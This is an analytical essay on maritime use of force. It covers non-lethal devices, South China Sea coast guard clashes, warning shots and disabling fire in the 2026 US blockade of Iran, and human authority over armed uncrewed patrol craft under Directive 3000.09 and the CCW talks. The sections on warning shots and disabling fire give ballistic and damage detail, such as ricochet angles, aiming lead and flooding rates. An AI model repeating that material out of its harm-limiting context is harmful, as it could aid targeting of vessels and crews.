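US policy also says that commanders need not try non-lethal weapons before lethal ones, as Procon's *Nonlethal Weapons and Intermediate Force* stresses. This is sensible when a boat full of explosives is seconds away. But it doesn't justify shooting at a smuggler's engine when the operator has a fouling line ready and knows it would stop the boat. Under *Saiga*, that shot would not be a last resort. Fitting a craft with a workable non-lethal device therefore leaves fewer situations in which the craft may lawfully use its gun.

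### Force without gunfire in the South China Sea

The fullest recent evidence of what these methods do comes from the South China Sea, although all the ships involved had crews. China's coast guard mostly uses them to keep Philippine vessels away from reefs that both countries claim. At one of these, Second Thomas Shoal, a small Philippine garrison lives aboard the *Sierra Madre*, a navy ship that the Philippines deliberately grounded there in 1999. Between 2021 and mid-2024, AMTI counted 10 publicly reported uses of force against the garrison's supply missions, or about one for every four missions, but supplies failed to get through only twice.

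In the most violent of these clashes, on 17 June 2024, Chinese personnel in small craft surrounded, rammed and boarded Philippine navy inflatables and damaged them with knives and axes. Bloomberg (2024) reported that a navy seaman, Jeffry Facundo, lost a thumb and later described the fight to a Senate hearing. According to DW's *South China Sea* (2024), the Filipinos had orders not to show their weapons. China's foreign ministry called its coast guard's conduct "professional and restrained" and said it had taken no direct measures against Filipino personnel. The coast guard blamed a dangerous approach by a Philippine ship but acknowledged "boarding inspections and forced evictions", which are difficult to reconcile with the ministry's denial.

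Water cannon have injured people more than once. In March 2024 they wounded seven Philippine navy personnel in two attacks, Corrales reported. On 30 April a jet hurt nobody but broke a steel railing on the patrol ship *Bagacay* at Scarborough Shoal and bent its canopy frame. Dela Cruz (2024), in *Water cannon incident shows China’s ‘lack of concern for reg’l peace’*, put the damage at 2 million pesos, roughly $35,000. At the same shoal on 16 September 2025, a jet shattered glass that injured someone on a Philippine fisheries vessel. China said the vessel had ignored warnings and rammed a Chinese ship, according to Reuters' *China Fires Water Cannon at Philippine Ships in South China Sea* (2025). China's video shows the two ships touching, but that alone doesn't establish who caused the contact.

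The two governments also disagreed about an October 2025 collision near a Philippine-held island. The Philippines said a Chinese ship had fired water at the *Datu Pagbuaya* and rammed its stern three minutes later, causing minor damage; China blamed the Philippines, DW reported.

On 12 December 2025, Chinese ships used water cannon on about 20 wooden fishing boats near Sabina Shoal. Three fishermen suffered bruises and open wounds, and one boat took on water. The Philippine Coast Guard said that crews of Chinese inflatables also cut anchor lines in strong currents, and that water cannon had never struck such boats before. Jones (2025), in *Philippines says China Coast Guard damages fishing vessels*, quoted a Chinese statement that mentioned loudspeaker warnings and manoeuvring, but not water cannon.

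Confrontations continued in 2026. On 20 July, Chinese personnel at Second Thomas Shoal repeatedly hit a Filipino sailor on the head with a wooden baton after he and his colleagues had asked them to back away, according to ABC News' *Philippines condemns Chinese coast guard for injuring Filipino sailor* (2026). China's foreign minister complained that the Philippines had rammed the Chinese boat, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, July 24, 2026* (2026). On 23 July, a Chinese ship at Scarborough fired a water cannon at a Philippine fisheries vessel for more than two minutes. The Philippines called this an indirect hit and a breach of the collision regulations, according to The Straits Times' *China fires water cannon on Philippine ship at Scarborough Shoal, Manila says* (2026). Bloomberg's *Three Clashes in a Week Escalate China Philippines Sea Feud* reported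 more water cannon use the next day, which China described only as "control measures".

### When compulsion stops being policing

On 5 December 2026 a Chinese coast guard ship fired a water cannon at the *Teresa Magbanua*, one of the Philippines' largest patrol ships, more than 100 nautical miles off Ilocos Norte province. The Philippine ship had gone there to stop a Chinese research ship from surveying without permission in the Philippine exclusive economic zone. ABC News' *US and Philippines condemn China's use of a water cannon* (2026) reported that the Chinese coast guard said the Philippine ship had threatened the survey and described its own response as "verbal warnings, route control and water cannon discharge".

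Following those steps in order doesn't give a coast guard authority over the other ship, even though they resemble a proper warning sequence. Even if its claim to the waters were valid, China could not arrest the *Teresa Magbanua*, which has immunity as a government ship. Lawyers disagree about how much force a coastal state may use to make such a ship leave its territorial sea, and the state has no general right to expel one from its exclusive economic zone.

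The fishermen at Sabina Shoal had no such immunity, so their case is closer to policing. A coast guard with authority over the fishery could order them to stop, inspect their catch and use limited force if they resisted. But the 2016 award left China without a lawful claim to fish there, and the Chinese ships were driving the boats away rather than investigating an offence. A coast guard that has neither jurisdiction nor any plan to inspect or arrest is mainly using force to control the area. The reasoning in *Guyana v. Suriname* suggests that this is a matter between states.

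An act can go beyond policing and still fall well short of an armed attack. The Philippine Coast Guard's spokesman, Jay Tarriela, called the incident that damaged the *Bagacay* "still not an armed attack". AMTI judged the June 2024 clash the closest yet to an attack that would trigger America's treaty duty to defend the Philippines. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. has said that the Philippines could invoke the treaty if a Filipino sailor is killed. Whether a water cannon starts a wider conflict could therefore depend on whether a sailor it knocks down falls overboard and drowns.

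### Fewer deaths or more compulsion

An uncrewed boat with non-lethal devices might reduce killing because nobody aboard has to shoot to survive. The *Rappahannock* shooting gives this some support, because a craft sent out ahead of the ship could have given the gunner more time. But the argument rests on one case and isn't backed by a trial comparing crewed and uncrewed patrols. Crewed ships can also hold their fire. AMTI found no use of firearms at Second Thomas Shoal up to mid-2024, despite the rammings. The Filipinos' orders to keep their weapons out of sight probably helped.

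The opposing worry is that force will be used more often if it is easy to use and seems harmless. At Second Thomas Shoal, AMTI recorded one use of force in 2021, none in 2022 and seven in the nine months from October 2023. The Philippine Coast Guard recorded 64 coercive or otherwise unlawful Chinese actions across Philippine waters in 2025, according to Inquirer's *West PH Sea*. That count includes shadowing and radio challenges, so it can't be compared with AMTI's. AMTI's *Occupational Risk* (2026) found that Chinese coast guard patrols at Scarborough rose sharply again in the first half of 2026, after a record year.

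These figures show that force without gunfire can become routine, even when it seldom achieves its immediate aim. They don't isolate the cause. The Philippines began publicising such incidents more actively in 2023, which alone would raise the count, and China may have decided to press its claims harder. Figures from crewed ships also can't show what removing the crews would do. But the August 2025 collision suggests that a commander would have one less reason to be cautious about blocking with an uncrewed boat, because it carries no sailors who could be killed.

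Uncrewed craft could make each encounter less deadly and still increase total deaths. If they halved the deaths per encounter but led a coast guard to use force three times as often, total deaths would rise by half. A coast guard should therefore record how often it uses each device and how many injuries result, both per year and per encounter. It should also require the same approval to fire a water cannon from an uncrewed boat as from a crewed ship.

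## Firing warning shots and disabling fire

When a crew has ignored every warning and non-lethal devices have failed, the patrol may have only its gun left. The gunner can fire warning shots that are meant to miss, or use disabling fire to stop the ship. Either can kill someone by accident.

### Where a warning shot goes

A gunner normally aims a warning shot at open water ahead of the bow, where the person steering is most likely to see the splash. Tracer makes the shot visible at night. Firing over the boat is more dangerous, because a round that drops a little low can hit the people in it. They also may not notice a shot that lands behind them.

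Rounds that hit the water at a shallow angle skip off it. For steel round shot, a rule of thumb puts the limiting angle at about 6.4 degrees (18 divided by the square root of the shot's density relative to water). A gun three metres above the sea, aimed at a spot 100 metres away, fires downwards at 1.7 degrees. Spinning, pointed bullets behave somewhat differently, but the margin is so large that the drafter should assume every warning shot from a small craft will skip. A heavy machine-gun round can travel more than six kilometres. A skipped round won't go as far, but nobody can predict its direction, so the gunner needs clear water well beyond the splash, which may not be available near a tanker anchorage.

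The shot also has to miss a moving boat. A heavy machine-gun round takes about two-thirds of a second to travel 500 metres, and a boat crossing at 30 knots moves 10 metres in that time. If the video and the firing command together add a second's delay, the boat moves another 15 metres, so a remote operator who aimed 25 metres ahead of the bow on the screen would hit the bow. The gun's aiming software can correct for this if it measures the delay, but the rules should still set a minimum miss distance and forbid warning shots when the delay exceeds a fixed limit.

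### Why gunners aim at engines and rudders

Disabling fire targets the engine or rudder, because a vessel can't keep going without an engine or hold a course without a rudder. Both parts are usually at the stern, away from the bridge and most of the cabins. A speedboat's engine is also easy to hit. US Coast Guard helicopter crews have stopped smugglers since 1999 by shooting their outboard motors with heavy rifles.

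People in a small boat may be sitting a metre or two from the motor, which is the target of disabling fire. An aiming error of one degree moves the shot 3.5 metres at a range of 200 metres, but only 35 centimetres at 20 metres. A small craft in waves rolls much more than one degree, so an uncrewed craft needs a gun mount that cancels out the craft's motion, and it should fire from as close as it safely can.

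A round that misses the motor can hit a fuel tank or the hull. Petrol vapour is heavier than air and collects in the bottom of a boat, where a spark can ignite it. A 12.7 mm bullet hole half a metre below the waterline lets in about 15 litres of water a minute. Ten such holes would let in about nine tonnes an hour, enough to sink many small boats before help arrives.

A merchant ship's engine is inside a steel hull and can weigh hundreds of tonnes. The machine gun on a typical uncrewed patrol boat can't reliably stop it, and an operator shouldn't threaten to use the gun for that. Navies use shells or missiles, which can start much larger fires. The engine room holds hot fuel and lubricating oil under pressure, and engineers, fitters and oilers work there, sometimes several ladders below the nearest exit. Many ships can smother an engine-room fire with carbon dioxide, but the gas would suffocate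 anyone still inside, so the crew should account for everybody before releasing it.

Disabling fire is more dangerous against a tanker because of its cargo. An empty tanker isn't necessarily safer, because its tanks may contain flammable vapour. Large tankers prevent explosions by filling the tanks with gas that contains too little oxygen for the vapour to burn, but the equipment that supplies this gas usually depends on machinery near the engine room. A hit there can both start a fire and cut off the gas supply. The disabled ship then drifts, perhaps towards other ships or a coast, until a tug arrives.

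### The wartime rule on resisting capture

Under the *San Remo Manual*, a blockading navy may capture merchant ships that it reasonably believes are breaching the blockade. It may attack those that "clearly resist capture" after a warning. The *Newport Manual* has the same rule. A navy may thus do more to a merchant ship in wartime than a coast guard may in peacetime. An attack can include sinking the ship, which was unlawful in the *I'm Alone* policing case.

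Under the policing rule from *Saiga*, a patrol must make every effort not to endanger life. Shooting a smuggler's outboard motor from close range can meet that standard, but firing a missile into an engine room where people may be working almost never could, because an ordinary customs or fishing offence does not justify that much risk to life.

The wartime rule has limits too. Merchant crews are normally civilians and do not lose their protection because their master refuses to stop. The attacker must therefore weigh their likely deaths in the wartime test of proportionality and take feasible precautions to spare them, including in its choice of weapon. A ship that disobeys may not be resisting capture if the navy has only ordered it to turn back and has not yet tried to capture it. A ship that sails on after many clear warnings probably meets the manual's separate test of intentionally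 and clearly refusing to stop, but a drifting ship that does not respond by radio may not.

### Ships disabled in the Iran blockade

The largest recent set of cases comes from the US blockade of Iran. Specialists dispute the blockade's legality. In the table, "munition" means what US Central Command calls a precision munition.

| Ship and flag | Date in 2026 | Warnings and time allowed | Weapon and target | Casualties |
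|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Touska*, Iran | 19 April | Warnings over six hours | Destroyer's gun, engine room | None reported |
| *Hasna*, Iran | 6 May | Several warnings | Fire from a Navy jet | None reported |
| *Sea Star III* and *Sevda*, Iran | 8 May | No number reported | Munitions from a Navy jet, smokestacks | None reported |
| *Lian Star*, Gambia | Around the end of May | More than 20 warnings | Hellfire missile | None reported |
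| *Marivex*, Palau | 8 June | Turned back three times earlier, then ignored directions | Munition from a Navy jet, engineering and steering spaces | None; fire aboard |
| *Settebello*, Palau | 9 June | Nearly 60 verbal warnings, eight shows of force, two final warnings; 15 minutes to leave the engine room | Munitions from an aircraft, engine room | Three killed |
| *Jalveer*, Guinea-Bissau | 10 June | Repeated directions | Two Hellfires, engine room | None reported |
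| *Vela Nova*, Panama | 11 August | Repeated warnings | Two Hellfires from a helicopter, engine room | None; fire aboard |
| *Ocean Molica*, Panama | 10 October | Repeated warnings | Munition from a fighter jet, stern | None |
| Cargo ship, St Kitts | 7 November | Repeated warnings; crew told to leave the targeted spaces | Munitions from an aircraft, stern | None reported |
| *Pacific Archer*, Palau | 26 November | No number reported | Munitions from an aircraft, stern | None |
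| *Fogas*, Angola | Announced 6 December | Warnings and repeated instructions | Munitions from an aircraft | None reported |

Accounts differ on whether the destroyer fired warning shots at the *Touska* before firing into the ship's engine room, so the case is poor evidence on whether warning shots work. The wartime rule requires a warning but not a warning shot, so knowing whether it did would not by itself decide whether the attack was lawful. The question would matter more to a coast guard, since a destroyer that follows a ship for six hours has plenty of time to fire a safe shot across its bow. In the reports on the later ships, the aircraft crews gave warnings and, in one case, fired flares and flew past, but there is no mention of warning shots.

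The running totals are easy to misread because Central Command restarted its count when the blockade resumed on 14 July, as Seapower's *CENTCOM Maintains Strict Enforcement of U.S. Blockade Against Iran* (2026) shows. In June, Central Command had counted nine ships disabled and 135 turned back. In August, MarineLink's *U.S. Fires to Disable Panama-Flag Ship Accused of Violating Iran Blockade* (2026) gave the new count as three disabled, 55 turned back and two boarded. The latest figures since July, from Goldberg's *US forces disable tanker in Gulf of Oman after repeated blockade violations* (2026), are seven disabled and 166 turned back.

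Across the two phases, at least 16 ships were disabled and 301 turned back, or about one disabled for every 19 turned back. The table leaves out three of the 16: a Botswana-flagged ship hit around the start of June and two hit in July. The 301 may count some ships more than once, since the *Marivex* had turned away three times. Still, most crews obeyed before anyone fired at them. The warnings probably worked partly because crews knew what had happened to other ships, so the figures can't show how well a warning would work without that threat.

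US forces also disabled more ships relative to the number they turned back, going from one for every 43 between July and 5 October to one for every nine between then and 6 December. The remaining blockade runners may have been more determined, or US forces may have become less patient. The change could also be partly chance, because US forces have disabled only seven ships since July.

In the October announcement published by Seapower, Central Command also said it had destroyed 13 commercial vessels in 12 weeks. It described them as violating the blockade or belonging to a "shadow network" run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It did not mention warnings to those crews. Destroying a ship goes beyond disabling fire, and to justify it the navy would have to show that each vessel had resisted capture or was a military objective for some other reason.

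US forces have aimed at different parts of the ships they disabled. Ceder's *US forces disable Iranian-flagged tankers trying to cross blockade* (2026) reported that a Navy jet hit the smokestacks of the *Sea Star III* and *Sevda* in May, two days after another jet disabled the *Hasna*. A smokestack is well above the waterline, and fewer people are likely to be near it than in the engine room. In June the aircraft crews aimed lower. MarineLink's *US Disables Tanker; Indian Crew Safe After Fire* (2026) reported a hit on the *Marivex*'s engineering and steering spaces, and Seapower's *U.S. Forces Disable 3rd Oil Tanker Violating Blockade in Gulf of Oman* (2026) reported two missiles into the *Jalveer*'s engine room.

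In October, Central Command began describing the target as the stern. gCaptain's *US Says It Disabled Cargo Vessel Trying To Run Iran Blockade* (2026) reports that description for the *Ocean Molica*, and Al-Monitor's *US disables ship trying to leave Iran* (2026) reports it for the *Pacific Archer*. US forces also hit the St Kitts-flagged ship in the stern, after telling its crew to leave the targeted spaces, according to gCaptain's *US Military Says It Disabled Cargo Vessel In Gulf Of Oman* (2026). Central Command may have moved the aim point away from the engineers after the deaths in June, or it may only have changed its wording, since a merchant ship's engine room is usually near the stern.

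Only one of the 13 ships in the table is known to have lost any crew, but 13 cases are too few to show that disabling a ship with a missile is low-risk. The true share of such attacks that kill someone could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about a third.

### Three deaths on the *Settebello*

The *Settebello* was a 29-year-old tanker with 28 people aboard, 24 of them Indian. Central Command said the strike took place at 11:14 p.m. on 9 June, according to Seapower's *CENTCOM Disables Non-Compliant Vessel in Gulf of Oman* (2026). That was probably US Eastern time, which Central Command used for the *Jalveer*, and would make it 7:14 a.m. on 10 June off Oman. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Confirms Attack That Left Three Missing from Product Tanker off Oman* reported that the ship sent a distress call early that morning from about 20 nautical miles off Sohar, describing severe engine-room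 damage and a massive fire.

Rescuers saved 21 of the Indians. According to The Week's *3 missing Indian sailors confirmed dead* (2026), the other three died: chief engineer Patnala Suresh, engine fitter Shivanand Chaurasiya and deck cadet Aditya Sharma. Two of them worked in the part of the ship that the aircraft crew had aimed at.

The fullest American account is in Newsday's *Disabled oil tanker received dozens of warnings before US opened fire* (2026). An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that the crew had dismissed nearly 60 verbal warnings and eight shows of force, including flares and low passes by aircraft. Two final warnings followed. The official said US forces had communicated with the ship dozens of times over the two weeks before the strike and had seen it try to break the blockade more than once. The count of warnings comes from this one anonymous official, who has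 an interest in defending the strike. Central Command said publicly that it gave the crew 15 minutes to get out of the engine room.

The ship's manager, IOS Marine, denied almost all of this. The company said that to the best of its knowledge "no warning call, message, or communication was ever successfully established" (Schuler, 2026, *Ship Manager Demands International Probe Into Fatal U.S. Attack on Tanker*). It also said the tanker had been stationary for about ten days and had nothing to do with Iranian oil. Independent trackers contradict the claim about oil. TankerTrackers.com said the ship had carried Iranian oil for at least five years, and the maritime intelligence firm Windward cited six changes of flag in six years and repeated false position signals.

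The trackers' evidence damages the company's credibility, but it doesn't show whether the crew heard the warnings. The company's wording is also consistent with US forces calling many times without getting an answer. If that happened, the number of calls adds little evidence of defiance. The flares and low passes are stronger evidence, because they would not have depended on the ship's radio, and a crew could hardly have missed all eight. If the official's account is right, the crew almost certainly knew that US forces wanted something from them.

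Knowing that is different from knowing that a missile will hit the engine room in 15 minutes. The order to leave was the warning the crew's lives depended on, and it would have been hard to convey with a flare. It had to reach the bridge in words, and someone there had to pass it to the engineers. Fifteen minutes should be ample time to climb out of an engine room, so the deaths suggest that the order never reached the three men, that they stayed or went back despite it, or that the fire caught them somewhere else. Bridge recordings might show which.

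The repetition may have weakened the final warnings, because a crew that had heard dozens of them over two weeks without being fired on had some reason to think the next one was also a bluff. But US forces had hit the *Marivex* only a day earlier, and the crew may have heard about it. A drafter can reduce the problem by making the last warning different from the others. It should include the space that the gun will hit, a countdown and where the crew should gather.

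If the American account is accurate, the warnings gave the master two weeks to turn back, and the strike kept the ship from delivering its oil. No spill was reported. But however many warnings were given, the aircraft crew could not have known whether the engine room was empty unless the ship had answered or they had seen everyone on deck.

India summoned the US chargé d'affaires and lodged "a strong protest" (South China Morning Post, *3 Indian sailors dead after US attacks commercial vessel off Oman*, 2026). On 12 June it protested again, a rare step. The foreign ministry objected to "lethal and deadly force against civilian shipping" and called such actions unacceptable (gCaptain, *Indians Grieve and Call for Action After US Strike Kills Seafarers*, 2026). The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told his Indian counterpart the same day that all commercial ships should immediately obey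 US forces. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, called for a full and transparent investigation (Louis, *UN maritime head condemns attack on tanker with India crew*, 2026).

Rubio's answer, which concerned the crew's duty to obey, only partly addressed India's complaint about the kind of force used. Even if the master was wrong to ignore the orders, the United States had to take feasible precautions to protect the engineers, who may have had no say in the decision.

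### Whether a boarding team could have stopped it

US forces had boarded other ships, including the *Tifani*. Marines took control of the *Touska* after the destroyer disabled it. In July, Central Command reported boarding two more "to ensure total compliance", according to *US Enforces Full Iran Blockade, Disables Two Ships* (2026). So US forces had teams trained to board ships. According to the official, they also had two weeks to bring a team to the *Settebello*.

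Boarding would have been easier still if the manager was right that the ship was drifting. A team can board a stationary tanker from a small boat or helicopter much more safely than a moving one, and the crew are not known to have been armed. Disabling a drifting ship's engine also achieves little at that moment. But Central Command said the tanker was moving through the Gulf of Oman when the aircraft fired. Given Windward's findings, satellite images or radar records could be better evidence of whether it was drifting than the ship's own position signals.

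A commander could reasonably have refused to risk a dozen marines by boarding the tanker on the morning of the strike. Iran had been attacking US forces with missiles, drones and small boats, and a US helicopter had been shot down that day. The boarding team would have had to stay within reach of those weapons while it took the tanker somewhere. But this danger is a much weaker reason for not boarding at any time in the two weeks, unless every day was equally dangerous.

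The other options were poor. Shouldering the tanker or fouling its propeller with lines would probably not have stopped a ship of that size. US forces could have followed it and tried to capture it further from Iran, but this would have tied up a warship and perhaps lost the cargo. They could also have aimed at the smokestack, as they had in May, or at the steering gear, where people seldom work for long. Hitting either is not certain to stop a ship, but the navy could have tried one of them before firing at the engine room.

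Boarding was therefore probably feasible at some point in the two weeks, though perhaps not on the day of the strike. Under the policing rule, that would make the strike very hard to defend, because the patrol would have had another way to stop the ship. Under the wartime rule, a navy need not board first, but it must still consider whether a different weapon or target would spare the crew.

An uncrewed craft could have improved the choice without firing. Its operator could have brought it close enough to repeat the order by loudspeaker, told the crew to gather on the foredeck, and counted them on camera. If the operator had counted only 25 of the 28 people, the strike could have been delayed.

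## Assigning each decision to a human

The commander of a crewed patrol ship answers for every step from the first hail to the last shot. Software, console operators and officers elsewhere share these steps on an uncrewed craft, and after a bad shooting each person may believe that somebody else made the decision. The craft's rules therefore need an authority table that lists who or what may take each step.

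### Singapore's patrol vessels

Singapore's navy has patrolled the Singapore Strait with armed uncrewed vessels since January 2025. Tham (2025), in *Navy’s unmanned vessels patrolling S’pore waters*, counted four, while Naval News' *Singapore USVs begin uncrewed patrols in busy waterways* reported three delivered and a fourth due. Each vessel is 16.9 metres long, can exceed 25 knots, and carries a siren, a strobe light, a searchlight, a long-range acoustic device, a laser dazzler and a 12.7 mm gun.

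The vessels steer themselves, using software that combines radar, charts and other ships' AIS broadcasts and follows the collision regulations. *The Republic of Singapore Navy's Unmanned Surface Vessels Progressively Operationalised*, a defence ministry fact sheet, reports that they have spent over 1,000 hours at sea without needing human intervention. That is a good record, although it is statistically compatible with needing help about once every 330 hours, or once in nine 36-hour patrols. People decide when to warn or fire, so the record is not evidence about whether software could make those decisions.

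MINDEF states in a footnote that navigation is autonomous but people operate the other systems remotely, including the audio warnings. Two people in an operations centre ashore run each vessel. According to Tham, an operator sets the mission and plots the course, and a team lead controls the loudspeaker, dazzler and gun. A person controls the gun remotely, whether it is firing warning shots or shooting at a target. *Making Waves in Maritime Security* (2025), by DSTA, the government agency that helped develop the vessels, also describes the two-person crew as issuing the warnings and investigating suspects.

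The navy's crewed patrol ships need at least 23 people for similar work. The uncrewed vessel needs far fewer, but on a crewed ship several people may notice that a boat has slowed or that someone on deck is waving. On the uncrewed vessel, the team lead is both in charge and at the gun, and only the person plotting the course can object. In the pair Tham described, that person was a conscript sergeant. Any shot that is not urgently needed to save lives should therefore require approval from a third person who is not controlling anything.

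### Who may take each step

The following table is a proposal for a coast guard craft equipped like Singapore's, plus a few other devices. "Commander" means an officer in the operations centre who is responsible for the patrol but does not operate the craft.

| Step | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol, avoid collisions, track a boat | Software | The operator can usually correct a mistake in time |
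| Call that identifies the coast guard and asks for a reply | Software | An unnecessary call costs the other crew a few seconds |
| Order to stop, or warning of what will follow | Operator | It uses the state's authority, and bad wording can turn it into a threat of force |
| Siren, blue light, repeats of an approved message | Software | The operator has already made the decision |
| Acoustic alarm tone or dazzler | Operator, for each use | Either can injure people at short range |
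| Blocking, fouling line or water jet | Operator, with any approval a crewed ship would need | People may fall overboard or collide |
| Warning shots | Commander approves, operator fires | Rounds can skip off the water towards other vessels |
| Disabling fire | Commander approves, operator fires | People may die, so somebody must confirm that no milder means is left |
| Fire to save lives from an imminent attack | Operator alone, if the commander cannot answer in time | Waiting may cost lives |
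| Hold fire or break off | Anyone, including software | A mistaken pause is usually less harmful than a mistaken shot |

Singapore is stricter than this on the first call, since a person sends even the audio warnings. It has two people for each vessel, which is enough to do this. Letting software make the first call is more useful to a service with fewer operators, and it saves time when a boat is approaching fast.

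The commander and the operator judge different parts of the decision to use disabling fire, and either can veto the shot. The commander knows what the boat is suspected of and how far away the boarding team is, and so can judge whether stopping the boat is worth the risk to the people aboard. The operator can see whether the boat is still refusing to stop and whether anyone is sitting beside the engine. Japan's law similarly divides the decision between the head of its coast guard and the officers at the scene.

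A coxswain alongside another boat can hear its crew shouting and see where they are sitting, while a remote operator has a video picture that may be a second old. This difference is a reason to require a commander's approval before an operator uses force, although US Coast Guard coxswains now make that decision themselves and a service could argue that operators deserve the same trust. Approval doesn't improve the picture, but it does make someone ask the operator what it shows.

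Singapore's dazzler needs an extra rule because it is paired with a machine gun. If the two turn together, an operator who dazzles a helmsman is also pointing the gun at him, and a frightened crew may shoot first. The gun should stay locked while the operator uses the dazzler, and the operator should tell the crew that the dazzler is only a light.

### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The best-known national standard is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". It also requires realistic testing, trained operators, legal review and controls that show which actions the system will take by itself.

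A person can exercise human judgment in this sense without approving each shot, by assessing the area, deciding to deploy the weapon and then letting it operate autonomously (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. A commander could therefore satisfy the directive by sending out a craft that chooses its own targets, provided it had passed the required reviews.

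The directive distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by who selects the target. A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selects one boat or a particular flotilla, even if software tracks the target and times the shot. It is autonomous if software selects the target, even if an operator can override it. An operator who approved fire at "any fast boat heading for the tankers" would be using an autonomous weapon, because approving a general class of targets does not count as selecting a target under the directive.

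A craft remains semi-autonomous if each human authorisation names a single target vessel. But the rules should also stop software from deciding when to fire. A boat's crew may slow down three seconds after the operator approves disabling fire, and the operator has to be able to see that before pulling the trigger.

Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The directive exempts four groups from this senior review, though not from its other requirements:

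- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or staffed bases against objects in sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vessels or vehicles against objects;
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vessels is oddly generous. A weapon defending a crewed ship qualifies only if the attack is time-critical or threatens to overwhelm the defences, but the directive sets no such condition for a weapon defending an uncrewed vessel. The directive's word for "objects" is "materiel", which could arguably include a speedboat with three people in it. A drafter should not use that argument to let software fire on a crewed boat, because police standards don't allow killing to protect a machine.

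The directive also binds only the Defense Department. The US Coast Guard normally belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, so a Coast Guard craft could fall outside it. The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Congress has legislated on notification of those waivers in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

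The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement, so the 2023 text is still the one to use. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a rushed update could compress testing or limit commanders' use of their own judgment (Gallego 2026). A Senate bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law, but it does not specify what human judgment would look like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

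### The Red Cross position and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross would set stricter limits. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It would allow others only where there are no civilians, and with limits on their targets, area and duration. A person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time. The ban on use near civilians would by itself rule out an autonomous gun near a tanker anchorage, since merchant crews and fishermen are civilians.

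Governments have discussed such limits for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the convention's group of government experts, would have states refrain from acquiring weapons that they could not use lawfully. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that leaves room for disagreement. At an informal session early in 2026, one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that did not allow such control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

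The experts held their last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and adopted their final report by consensus on the last day, their chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting. But states had not agreed on what the report's references to control require of an operator. Turkey's delegate said, according to a United Nations transcript, that these references created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon.

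The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law adequate. The convention works by consensus, so their opposition was enough to block the mandate. The experts will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. The Red Cross said it regretted the outcome.

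Those who want a binding treaty argue that the existing laws of war were not written for machines that choose targets. In August, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate. By the conference, according to Jurist, the group counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The American directive also supports their case, because one memorandum can start its revision and one official can waive its main review.

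A broad ban could also include weapons that few people want to give up. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that the usual definition covers missile interceptors that have existed for decades. A ship's crew may have no time to approve each interception. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* adds that people routinely confuse categories of weapon, which makes a precise rule harder to write. A treaty that required a person to approve every shot would also create a military weakness, because an enemy could stop an uncrewed warship from firing by jamming its radio link. A state that refused to join the treaty would not have this weakness.

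The military objection has some merit in war but very little in policing. A coast guard that loses contact with its craft can let a smuggler go and arrest him another day, so a binding rule would barely hinder its work. Coast guards also don't need to wait for 2028, because the *Saiga* standard already makes force a last resort, and somebody has to judge when milder means have been exhausted.

### Whether these standards cover non-lethal devices

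Directive 3000.09 expressly covers both lethal and non-lethal force. It exempts non-lethal systems from senior review only when they use non-kinetic force against objects. This excludes a dazzler aimed at a helmsman, because it acts on a person, and a fouling line, because it acts physically. If software selected the target for either, the system would probably need senior review, unless the fouling line qualified under the separate exemption for defending an uncrewed vessel.

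The UN text is less likely to cover such devices. Lundgren and Wood quote the experts' 2026 definition, which covers systems able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". They think this is still too broad, since debris from an intercepted missile can kill someone on the ground. By the same reasoning, it could cover a water cannon that knocks a sailor overboard. But a government that wanted to automate its water cannon would probably reply that the definition applies to weapons meant to kill.

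The drafter should follow the American approach on this point and put every device that can hurt someone in the authority table. Otherwise a service could automate the dazzler and the water jet, the devices it is likely to use most, without breaking any rule on autonomous weapons.

### How a person can be in control only on paper

An authority table names a person for each decision, but that person may be busy, rushed or badly informed. This happens most easily when one operator has too many craft to supervise. In *Developing operator capacity estimates for supervisory control of autonomous vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight. They performed significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. The results suggested that people's performance begins to decline when they are busy more than about 70% of the time.

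That threshold is too generous for a warning sequence, because the work comes in short bursts that cannot be postponed. Suppose each craft challenges two boats an hour, at random times, and each challenge needs two minutes of an operator's full attention. With *n* craft, the chance that a new challenge begins while another is in progress is 1 − e^(−(*n* − 1)/15).

| Craft per operator | Share of time busy | Chance that a new challenge overlaps another |
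|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 6% |
| 6 | 40% | 28% |
| 10 | 67% | 45% |

An operator with ten craft would be under the 70% threshold, but nearly half of all challenges would begin while another was still going on. Attackers could also send several boats at once. An operator can watch several craft while they are only patrolling, but once one craft orders a boat to stop, a colleague should take over the others.

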